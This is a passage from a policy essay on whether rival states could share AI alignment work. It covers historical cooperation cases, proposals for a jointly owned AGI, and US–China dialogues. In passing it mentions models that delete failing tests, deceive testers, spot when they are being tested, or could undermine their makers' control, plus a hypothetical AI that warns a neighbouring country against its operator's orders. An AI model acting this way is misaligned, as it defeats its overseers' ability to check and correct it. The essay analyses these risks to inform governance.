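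Two weeks after that invasion, CERN suspended Russia's observer status. It then let its five-year agreement with Russia expire on 30 November 2024. By that autumn, the decision affected fewer than 500 of about 17,000 scientists, according to a spokesman in Dawn's *500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*. About 90 others had kept their places by moving to institutes outside Russia. CERN and its partners have to cover 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and replace equipment worth 50 million francs.

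CERN made an exception for Dubna, which is formally an international organisation, although nearly 80 percent of its budget and 93 percent of its staff are Russian. Work already under way can continue, but nobody may start a new joint project. Ukraine's delegate to CERN warned that the link gives Russian spies access to the latest science, according to Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024). That objection is fairly weak because CERN has to publish its results. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on a CERN experiment, pointed out to Physics Today that Dubna collaborates with at least 78 Russian institutes under sanctions for supplying the military, which is a better objection. Others want to keep one channel open for when the war ends.

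### Space

In July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. Engineers from both countries had agreed on a design for the docking ring, and each side built its own half. Apollo held pure oxygen at low pressure and Soyuz held ordinary air, so the Americans built an airlock between them and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz. None of this required either side to explain its rockets, which were closely related to its missiles. But NASA was about to send astronauts into a Soyuz and wanted to know why three cosmonauts had died in one in 1971, so the Soviets told it about the valve that had failed.

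The United States and the Soviet Union each paid for their own spacecraft. They discussed further joint flights, but relations worsened. In 1982 President Reagan let their space agreement lapse to protest martial law in Poland.

Cooperation resumed after the Cold War. In 1993 the United States invited Russia to join what became the International Space Station, partly to keep Russian rocket engineers from selling their skills to countries such as Iran. Bucknall and colleagues cite the station as a case of rivals pooling expertise and resources that none had alone. Russian engines keep the station at the right height and American solar panels supply much of its power, so either country would struggle to run it without the other. In 2022 the European Space Agency ended a joint Mars mission with Russia, but NASA and the Russian space agency agreed to keep flying each other's crews to the station.

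Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China or Chinese companies, and from hosting official Chinese visitors. The ban does not apply if a law specifically allows the work, or if NASA certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work will not pass on technology important to national or economic security and will not involve officials directly involved in human rights abuses. Supporters of the ban point to spying and to the Chinese military's role in the country's space programme.

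The ban doesn't cover multilateral projects, and in 2023 NASA used this exception to let American scientists apply to study Moon rocks that a Chinese probe brought back. The ban did not stop China from completing its own space station in 2022, though nobody can say how much sooner China might have finished it with American help.

### Conditions that recur

| Case | Shared | Withheld | Who paid | Military or commercial value | What ended or preserved it |
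|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion, 1956–58 | Theory, experiments, failures | Bomb designs | Each state, for its own work | Some military value; sales decades away | Scientists kept meeting |
| ITER | Reactor design and results | Some companies' manufacturing methods | The EU and six other members | Low so far, but rising | Members need one another's parts |
| Smallpox | Vaccine, methods, samples | Soviet weapons work | Mainly the affected countries | Cheap vaccine; the virus could be a weapon | The campaign succeeded |
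| CERN and Russia | Data, staff, equipment | Whatever a state considers sensitive | Mainly CERN's members | Almost none | The war in Ukraine ended most of it |
| Apollo–Soyuz | Docking design, accident details | Rockets | Each state, for its own craft | High for rockets, low for docking | Relations worsened |
| Space station | Operations, crews, research | Rocket technology | Mainly the United States | High for rockets | Each side depends on the other |
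| NASA and China | Very little | Almost everything | No joint budget | High for rockets | US law prevents most of it |

Rival states cooperate more easily on science that is far from weapons, but they have also cooperated on science close to them. The smallpox virus was a potential weapon, and the rockets that launched Apollo and Soyuz came from the same industries as nuclear missiles. In both cases the two sides found something they could share without exposing the dangerous part. Laser fusion stayed secret for longer because it was harder to separate what could be shared from what was dangerous. Distance from weapons does not guarantee cooperation either. Particle physics has almost no military use, yet CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia.

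Distance from the market seems to matter more now than it did in the Cold War, when governments did most of this work themselves. Fusion is a good test because it is getting closer to the market. Investors have put billions of dollars into private fusion companies, which keep many of their designs secret, and Bucknall and colleagues note that some are on course to overtake ITER. Fission reactors are a partial counterexample. Governments disclosed much of that technology at an earlier Geneva conference, in 1955, even though they expected to sell reactors. They wanted foreign customers, and they kept uranium enrichment secret.

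Rival states worked together on ITER because it cost too much for one state, and the same reason largely explains the International Space Station. It doesn't explain smallpox eradication, for which international aid came to $98 million over 13 years, an amount either superpower could have paid alone. They needed each other because the Soviet Union could make enough vaccine and the United States had money and influence in countries where Moscow had little. A state that can afford to work alone may do so once others shut it out, as China did with its space station.

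Every lasting project here produced something that all its members wanted. Apollo–Soyuz did so only in part. A common docking system might have helped in a rescue, but the flight was mostly a political gesture, and neither side lost much by stopping when the politics changed. A shared benefit is not always enough to bring a state in. The United States stayed out of the smallpox eradication effort until 1965.

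Joint science may also require the rivals to be roughly equal in the field. Kurchatov spoke after the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb, and his audience turned out to know about as much as he did, so both sides could release their research without falling behind. In 2011 the United States was well ahead of China in space, and Congress expected most of the knowledge to flow to China.

### How alignment compares

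Alignment work offers a common benefit, since every country would lose from an AI takeover, just as every country was at risk from smallpox. But smallpox was killing two million people a year, and health officials in Moscow and Washington could count the deaths. No AI takeover has happened, so a government will see a benefit in preventing one only if it accepts a forecast that one could occur.

Alignment also has commercial and military value, because companies and armies both want AI that follows instructions. Rivals would have to find some piece of alignment work that, like a docking ring, each side can use without seeing the rest of the other's work. A shared way of recording how models deceive their testers might qualify, but a method for making agents reliable at programming probably would not.

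Rival states have little financial reason to pool their alignment work. Some alignment experiments are very cheap, and the large AI companies can pay for much bigger ones. Safety research on the very largest models is the exception, and its cost has encouraged proposals for an AI version of CERN. Sharing methods also would not make rivals depend on each other as the space station does. Either country could stop sending methods and keep using those it had already received, so a political quarrel could end the exchange as easily as one ended most of CERN's work with Russia.

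China and the United States appear to be more equal in alignment work than they were in space in 2011. Their models are close in capability, and laboratories in both countries train them in similar ways, so each side would probably recognise much of what the other told it. The main inequality is in computing power, where the United States is far ahead.

### Opening alignment as governments opened fusion

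The case for treating alignment like fusion begins with how little fusion researchers had achieved by 1958. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva that year with what Robin Herman, quoted in ITER's account, calls "a parallel history of frustration". Alignment researchers are in a similar position today, with partial methods and a growing list of failed approaches. If both sides are failing in the same way, secrecy protects little, and neither side can find that out until one shares its results.

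Kurchatov also didn't wait for a treaty. The head of an AI laboratory in Beijing or San Francisco could give a comparable lecture on how its models cheat and which remedies failed, and American export rules generally allow this if the lecture is open to the public. Kurchatov was well placed to separate peaceful fusion research from weapons research because he worked on both. Likewise, the people who train frontier models are best placed to see which safety results would reveal how they make a model more capable. The British measurements in Moscow suggest that a country can come to trust a rival's surprising result by testing it with its own instruments, although a temperature is much easier to measure than a model's intentions.

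The case against rests mainly on money and speed. In 1958 no company was losing customers to a rival with better fusion research, but a company that published its best alignment methods today might lose customers within months. Governments also can't simply release a company's research as they released their own. The 28 months between Kurchatov's lecture and full declassification did little harm when useful fusion was decades away, but an AI alignment method could be out of date before officials agreed to release it.

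Officials can also misjudge what is safe to share. The fission technology that governments released in 1955 included ways of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. India built a plant that used such a process, and plutonium from it went into the nuclear device India tested in 1974. An alignment method might likewise prove more useful for capability or for weapons than anyone expected, and nobody could take it back once it was shared.

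Sharing fusion research did not bring quick success, either. Nearly 70 years after Geneva, no fusion power station exists. This is a reason not to expect shared alignment research to succeed before someone builds a dangerous system. It is a weak argument for secrecy, though, since tokamaks would probably have spread more slowly without the exchange.

The arguments for openness are strongest for work that doesn't yet succeed and that nobody can sell, such as records of failed methods, ways of detecting deception, and theories of how to control systems much more capable than today's. They are weak for methods that already make commercial agents more reliable. Which work falls into each group will change, as it has in fusion, where private companies now keep designs secret in a field that governments once opened completely. Rivals will find it easier to share part of alignment before that part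 has customers, although they will also know least then about what they might be giving away.

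## Building one shared AI: ownership, control and values

Under methods-sharing, the United States and China would each still build their own AI. Some researchers would prefer that nations build and align one advanced AI together, so that none of them has to race. Most of these researchers mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people do.

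A joint project gives up the separation that Hinton's proposal depends on. To align a model, engineers have to train, test and look inside it, so they need its weights and the details of its training. For the programming model that deletes failing tests, those details also show how it became good at programming. Either both countries see the weights and training details, or one country hosts the model and the other trusts the host. Engineers also take what they learn back to their own countries.

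### An AI version of CERN

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI, says his own definition leaves several things open, including the project's goals, the countries involved and whether it would start from scratch or build on existing companies.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. Its first members would be EU and EEA states and partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, which is several times CERN's budget for the same length of time. The EU, member states and private partners would pay most of this, with some income from licences and renting out computing power. A board of member countries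 would have the final say, advised by two expert boards.

The proposed laboratory resembles CERN only loosely. CERN has to publish its results, but Petropoulos and colleagues would keep the laboratory's most sensitive work in-house and use tiers of membership to limit later members' access to it. Neither the United States nor China would be a founder. Because the laboratory is meant to make Europe competitive, it would add a competitor to the AI race rather than end the race.

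The European Commission has announced a body called RAISE to support AI in science. The Centre for Future Generations, which published the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, thinks RAISE could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it well. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

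### One legal developer

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose creating the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would make cloud companies block any training run outside the institution that exceeds 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would control the supply of AI chips. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical images, could continue.

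The United States and China could lead the project, and any country could join by signing the treaty. The weights would stay in an isolated facility in a neutral place such as Singapore. Staff would need background checks, and MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with member governments. Both rivals would have to trust the institution with the technology, which neither would hold itself.

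MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and build stronger ones only after proving these safe. It would first share scientific discoveries, perhaps new medicines, because giving a discovery to one more country costs almost nothing. Members would later share the economic gains too.

Hausenloy and colleagues expect members to support the project collectively but give no voting rule or formula for dividing the cost. The lack of a voting rule is a serious gap, because whoever controlled MAGIC would control the only advanced AI in the world. Hausenloy and colleagues also set aside whether governments would ever agree to the ban. Miotti and Wasil (2023) explain in *Taking control* that the ban is essential to the plan because, without a global limit on computing power, MAGIC would have to race like everyone else.

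### How Intelsat shared ownership and votes

Intelsat was an international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recommends it as a model because satellites, unlike particle physics, were both profitable and strategically important.

In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company mandated to create a global satellite system with other countries. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed interim agreements. They invested money and paid to use the satellites, and in return received a profit on their investment and free access to technical information. The signatories promised to negotiate permanent terms later, which let them postpone their hardest disagreements.

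| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Important decisions | US votes plus another 12.5%; for some, plus 8.5% after 60 days | Weighted votes in some bodies, one vote per country in the assembly |
| Management | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition lasting until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible under a set procedure |

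Each country's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. They counted long-distance calls within a country, so calls to Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 percent of the votes, so the European members could delay a decision but could not block it forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

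The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite system alone. It chose a joint project because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to prevent a monopoly by the telephone company AT&T. It also kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, partly because it feared the Soviet Union would delay them. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. The Soviet Union launched a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

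Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will accept some limits on its control to gain allies, but poor evidence that rivals can own a strategic technology together, because the main rival was never a partner. Armed forces also kept their own classified satellites, and American arms export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them.

### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) presents a draft treaty, with the caveat that many details are probably wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, which leaves room for China to join later as an ordinary member.

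Members would pay for their shares and vote in proportion to them. The United States would have 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23 percent, though companies would get no votes. The last 10 percent would go to countries that follow the rules, including countries that never join. Half of this 10 percent would be split equally between them and half by population. If every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 percent of the project this way and Tuvalu about 0.03 percent.

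The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and what values to give it, would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders, so at least five other founders would have to agree. The founders together would hold 67 percent of the votes, just over two-thirds, so the other countries combined could not block a major decision that all the founders supported. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and those shares did not count, the United States alone would have 68 percent of the votes, and only the other founders could restrain it.

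The project would hire a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI to build the AI. Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among the nine founders, if technically feasible, so that six would have to agree to unlock them.

Cryptographers already know how to divide a key in this way. In the simplest version, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each government receives one other point on the line. No government can work out the key from its own point, because lines through that point can cross the axis at any height, but any two governments can combine their points to find the line. To require six governments, cryptographers use a curve that takes six points to determine. Dividing the key protects stored weights, but someone has to unlock the weights to run the model, and on ordinary hardware whoever controls the machine could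 then read them. Half of the computing power would be in the United States, so Forethought also proposes kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could use.

Outside projects would need permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, 1,000 times MAGIC's limit. Countries that complied could buy access to the AI, trade in its products, and receive a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. China would have to choose between a small share in an American-led project and exclusion. China would probably reject both, because its July 2025 plan, published in translation by Geopolitechs (2025), treats the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI and calls for respect for sovereignty.

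### Shares in a company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies, probably American, develop AGI without a new international organisation and sell shares to people and governments worldwide. Even rival states could buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent each. The companies would hold the model weights. The US government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them, and profits would go to shareholders and, through taxes, to governments.

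Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than a project owned by the United States alone. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, owned AGI equally and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for the world's shares today is between 0.90 and 0.92.

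Control could be divided much less equally than profit. In Bostrom's example, an ordinary share has one vote and a special share has up to 1,000. If 1 percent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom gives these numbers only as an illustration and hopes that voting rights would also be widely spread.

This plan keeps more of Hinton's separation than the others, because a foreign shareholder gets money and some influence without seeing how the AI works. But the shareholder has to trust the host. To make seizure harder, Bostrom suggests data centres that run only while enough foreign governments keep sending them a coded message. He accepts that owning shares would not currently persuade rivals to give up their own projects.

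### Pooling by middle powers

Other countries have a different reason to pool their resources, because they fear depending on American or Chinese AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, compared with 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries together. It projects that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computers for it will cost $20.6 billion.

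Abecassis and colleagues think these countries could afford the project together. The EU plans five large data centres with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The partners would run the project collectively, keep its computing on their own territory as far as possible and have guaranteed access to its models. Abecassis and colleagues also point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who have moved to California, so it measures how many researchers the partners might attract rather than how many they already have.

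The idea still had supporters in 2026. In September The Korea Times published an article urging middle powers to split the cost of training models with built-in safety guarantees. Its author, Nicolas Miailhe, had also signed the blueprint, so the article is not independent support. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) doubts that middle powers can match the United States or China in everything from chips to applications, and advises them against seeking self-sufficiency. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends sharing procurement, standards and verification. Chatham House describes another option, in which a country commits to American or Chinese AI in exchange for guaranteed access. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, complains that no advocate of a frontier project has worked out how to protect it from both American pressure and angry voters at home.

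A successful middle-power project would also add a competitor. In the simplest race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, with both enmity and the range of capability set at 1, adding a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. Abecassis and colleagues see the project's AI models partly as leverage in later talks on AI, and those talks might reduce enmity.

| Design | Who joins | Who pays | Who holds the weights | Votes | Who benefits | Outside projects |
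|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European CERN for AI | EU and EEA states, close partners | EU, members, companies | The institution, for in-house work | Board of member countries | Mainly Europe | Continue |
| MAGIC | Any state that signs | Members | One isolated facility | No rule | All signatories | Banned above a limit |
| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders, then others | Shareholders | Split among the founders | By shares; US has 52% | Shareholders and compliant countries | Need permission above a limit |
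| Open global investment | Investors anywhere | Shareholders | The company | By shares, some with extra votes | Shareholders, and states through taxes | Continue unless governments stop them |
| Middle-power project | Countries other than the US and China | Members | Members, as far as possible | Collective | Members | Continue |

### Objections and replies

A shared project could be easy to steal from. Bostrom warns that staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, and could pass on code or weights before anyone had made the AI safe. A reader's comment on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suggests that this risk alone might make such a project undesirable. Hausenloy and colleagues reply that secrets can be kept, and point to the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had come to Los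 Alamos with the British delegation, gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and a shared AI would need large numbers of foreign partners.

The partners might also fail to agree. In Forethought's plan, a model stays locked up if they deadlock over releasing it, which is fairly safe unless an outside project catches up. A deadlock over withdrawing a dangerous model would be much worse. The partners could avoid this by making a model hard to release and easy to stop, but then any government able to shut the model down alone could threaten to do so whenever it lost a vote. Intelsat's members usually agreed, but they were mostly allies making decisions about satellites, so rivals sharing an AI may find agreement harder.

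If only one advanced AI exists, whoever controls it could become extremely powerful. Forethought argues that several democracies are less likely than one to let a leader seize control, because each would fear the others and insist on safeguards. This is reasonable, but the safeguards have to work even against the country hosting the AI. In June 2026 the US government cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's best models with a single letter, and its allies got no exemption. A partner country would want a kill switch that still worked after the host had cut off its access.

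The hardest problem is that countries may keep racing. Bostrom points out that a joint project removes no rivals unless states also agree to ban their own projects, and he thinks there is little political will for that now. To enforce a ban, governments would need checks on undeclared training that researchers have not yet perfected. Forethought proposes training runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that the joint project has enough of a lead to slow down at dangerous moments. It accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. If the lead turned out smaller than planned, the project would have sped up the race and gained little time for safety.

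Supporters can reply that rivals also race when each has a national project, and that a state that owns part of a shared AI loses less if that AI comes first. This argument is strongest for a project that includes both the United States and China. Of the designs here, only MAGIC gives both a leading role from the start, and it depends on the most demanding ban.

### Whom the AI should serve

With methods-sharing, each country chooses its own AI's values, whereas the owners of a shared AI have to choose its values together. Suppose they let a health ministry use it to answer the public's questions, and the ministry tells it not to discuss a new outbreak. A caller asks whether the disease has reached her city. An AI that obeys its operator would refuse to answer, while one that serves its users would tell her. An AI that cares for humanity would consider how to save the most lives, and might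 warn the neighbouring country without asking anyone.

Hinton's idea of a maternal AI is close to the last of these. It would protect people from a bad operator, but it would also act on its own judgement against the wishes of those in charge, which alignment is partly meant to prevent. Governments would probably prefer an obedient AI, but in a shared project they would first have to agree on whom it should obey when two of them give it opposite orders.

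### Chinese and American rules

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and may not generate content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. They must also prevent discrimination and improve accuracy. A technical standard from 2024 turns these duties into tests. A model has to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 or more questions. It must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list and at most 5 percent of those on a permitted list.

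The American order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, is much narrower because it covers only language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful, prioritise historical accuracy and admit uncertainty. They must also be politically neutral, and the order's main example of an ideology that should not shape their answers is "diversity, equity and inclusion". Developers may still build in ideological judgements if users ask for them or can easily see them.

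Both texts require accuracy, but they conflict on questions such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. The American order calls for an accurate account, while a Chinese service would have to avoid the subject. They also differ on fairness. Under the Chinese measures, developers must guard against discrimination when they choose data and design algorithms. The American order says such efforts have distorted answers, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures.

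The owners could avoid many of these disputes by running the same weights with different instructions and filters in each country. That would settle what the AI tells people, but the owners would still need rules that apply to all of them about what it may do. For example, national filters would not help if one owner asked the AI to look for weaknesses in another owner's power grid.

### A narrow common floor

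One option is for the countries to agree on very few values and leave the rest to each country. The AI would never try to take control from people or help anyone commit mass killing, and people would always be able to correct it or shut it down. Parts of this already have support in both China and the United States. Premier Li Qiang said in Shanghai in 2025 that humanity should control AI, according to Geopolitechs. Washington and Beijing agreed in 2024 not to let AI make decisions about nuclear weapons, according to The Korea Times.

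Even this short list is difficult to write. The American and Chinese armed forces both plan for nuclear war, so a rule against helping with mass killing would either forbid some of their current work or need an exception for it. The phrase "human control" leaves open which humans would have control. Forethought's draft treaty would stop the AI from being loyal to any one country or person, but a government that wants AI to protect its own rule would struggle to accept that. A rule against the AI itself seizing power is easier to write, because no government would gain from breaking it.

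Rivals could adopt such a floor without a shared AI. Each could train its own models to respect it, using whatever alignment methods they had exchanged. The values they are most likely to agree on are therefore a weak reason to build one AI together.

### Asking the public

Governments could also ask people what they want. Surveys are cheap, but people can only answer the questions they are given. In a citizens' assembly, a randomly chosen group hears from experts and debates for several days. Online platforms such as Polis let many people propose statements and vote on each other's.

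Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used the Polis software in 2023 to write principles for a language model. About 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote alike. To find statements that both groups supported, it estimated the chance that a member of each group agrees as (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2), then multiplied the two estimates. A statement with 80 percent support in both groups scores about 0.64. One with 95 percent support in a group of 900 and 20 percent in a group of 100 scores about 0.19, although 87.5 percent of all participants agree with it.

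The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's. The two lists shared about half their ideas. The models did equally well in language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias in a test covering nine social categories. The two models had similar political leanings, so either the lists differed little in practice or the tests were too crude to show the difference.

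This way of scoring suits a shared AI because a large country could not outvote a small one. But it drops disputed statements without settling the disputes. For example, the American participants disagreed about a statement that AI should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so it did not make the final list. A list that both Americans and Chinese agreed on might be very short, and Chinese participants might not feel free to say what they think.

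Some evidence suggests that countries could agree on a short list of values. The Moral Machine, an online experiment published in 2018, collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories on whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. Across most of the world, people preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals. The preference for saving the young varied more, and was weaker in many East Asian and Muslim countries. The participants were volunteers with internet access, so they do not represent their countries.

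### Bostrom's common good principle

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed a "common good principle", under which people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. A company could still profit under this principle. It could keep its earnings up to some very high limit, such as a trillion dollars a year, and share anything above that equally among everyone on Earth.

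If a company earned $9 trillion in a year under that rule, $8 trillion would go to the world's roughly 8 billion people, or about $1,000 each. That is more precise than most promises about sharing the benefits of AI, though governments would still have to make the company pay. Bostrom's 2025 investment model is less demanding. Shareholders would keep the profits after tax, and Bostrom hopes that charities and public funds would own a large part of the company. The principle is less specific about values than about money, since rivals would still have to decide which ideals they widely share. But a laboratory or a government could commit to the profit rule before rivals agreed on those ideals, and before anyone knew who would have to pay.

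## What governments and scientists have agreed so far

Some American and Chinese researchers already publish alignment work together. Their governments have exchanged much less, mostly joint statements and promises to talk.

### Papers written together

Researchers worldwide published about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University. About 40 percent had an author in the United States and 12 percent had one in China. So at most 12 percent had authors in both countries, and the true share was probably far smaller. The Observatory defines safety broadly, so only some of these articles are about alignment.

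In AI research as a whole, the two countries work together more than any other pair. Stanford's AI Index counted about four times as many joint papers in 2021 as in 2010, although the number grew by only 2 percent from 2020 to 2021.

*AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey*, first released in 2023, is a good example of a joint paper. Most of its authors were at Peking University, and others were at American universities, including Carnegie Mellon. The survey describes how developers train models to behave well and check whether the training worked. A laboratory in either country could use it as a textbook, but almost everything in it was already public.

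This work fully counts as alignment research, and both sides contribute to it. But it leaves out most of what the frontier companies know, because university researchers rarely see how those companies train their best models.

### Meetings of scientists

Since 2023, a small group of senior scientists from China and the West has met regularly at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, including copying or improving itself without human approval and seeking undue power.

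Hinton took part in the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, just before his speech there. The participants warned that some AI systems could already undermine their makers' attempts to control them. They asked governments to set red lines that other countries can check, and to require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it. They also wanted more money for research, first on detecting deception and then on systems that are safe by design.

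The Shanghai statement shows that prominent scientists in both countries agree about the danger and, roughly, about what to do. But the participants were self-selected, and none of them can commit a government or a company. They exchanged opinions about which alignment problems matter most but did not agree to share unpublished solutions.

The Singapore Consensus is more useful to a working researcher because it divides the field into specific problems. The first edition, from 2025, covers assessing the risks of an AI system, developing a trustworthy one and controlling it after release. Alignment falls under the second of these. Two rival laboratories could use the list to avoid repeating each other's work, though they would have to tell each other what they were working on.

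Companies have made joint promises too. In Seoul in May 2024, Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the same safety commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company promised to publish its plan for handling severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep those risks below a limit it had set. Each company also decides for itself whether it has kept to that limit.

### A common assessment of the evidence

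The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a shared account of what researchers know but makes no policy recommendations. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated members of its advisory panel.

The 2026 edition covers general-purpose AI, including ways to test and control it. It notes that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Officials in Beijing and Washington could both start from this finding without trusting each other's experts.

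The US government has become less willing to join this kind of assessment. Time magazine reported that the United States, which had backed the first edition, declined to back the second, and that Bengio confirmed this. In the same month, the United States was one of two countries to vote against the membership of a new UN scientific panel on AI. American scientists can still contribute to both, so the main loss is political. Chinese officials have less reason to treat an assessment as common ground if the US government has refused to endorse it.

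Neither assessment draws on much secret material. They could help convince a government that a takeover is a danger, which Hinton's argument requires, but its laboratories would learn little from them that is not already in published papers.

### Joint tests without China

The governments that have gone furthest in comparing test methods are mostly American allies. Their AI safety institutes formed a network in 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member, but in early 2025 several Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the foreign institutes.

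The network has run three joint exercises:

1. In November 2024 the institutes tested one of Meta's open models, Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, invented facts and use of several languages. They found that small differences in how each institute set up a test could affect the results.
2. In the next exercise, institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried two open models in ten languages, looking at matters such as privacy, crime and jailbreaks. The models' safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area. The institutes used a language model to mark the answers, and people still had to check its marks.
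3. In mid-2025 they tested AI agents. One group looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another looked at cyberattacks. Settings such as the number of attempts an agent gets could change its score, and testers had to read through what an agent did as well as look at the final result.

These findings are about how to measure a model's behaviour. If friendly institutes get different scores from the same public model, a difference between American and Chinese scores in a later exchange would prove very little until the two sides had agreed on every test setting.

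The exercises would have been fairly easy to open to China. The models were already public, so no country had to expose its own, and the ten languages included Mandarin and Cantonese. Politics therefore explains China's absence better than the risk of leaking technology does.

The United States tests Chinese models on its own. In September 2025, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. DeepSeek could use this finding to fix its model. But the Center published it in a comparison that favoured American companies, and Chinese engineers had no say in the method, so they would have reason to distrust the result.

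### China's proposed organisation

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with the city as its likely headquarters. China said the organization would coordinate development, rules and technical standards, and help poorer countries use AI. Xi Jinping promoted the idea again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn.

Three days before Li's speech, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that aimed to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Washington seems unlikely to join a new one based in Shanghai. On 28 September 2026, a journalist asked whether the US-China dialogue would be a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered that the UN should remain the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges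 with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Xinhua's report of his answer does not mention the proposed organisation. China has described an organisation that would deal mainly with rules and access to AI, with alignment research at most a small part of its purpose.

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They met privately for one day and issued no joint statement. The American side raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side complained about American technology restrictions. They did not hold a second round under President Biden.

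One specific agreement followed the talks. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The agreement required little of either government, since neither had said it wanted to give that decision to a machine, and it included no way to check compliance. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report from May 2026, notes that little further cooperation had followed.

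### From Beijing to Washington in 2026

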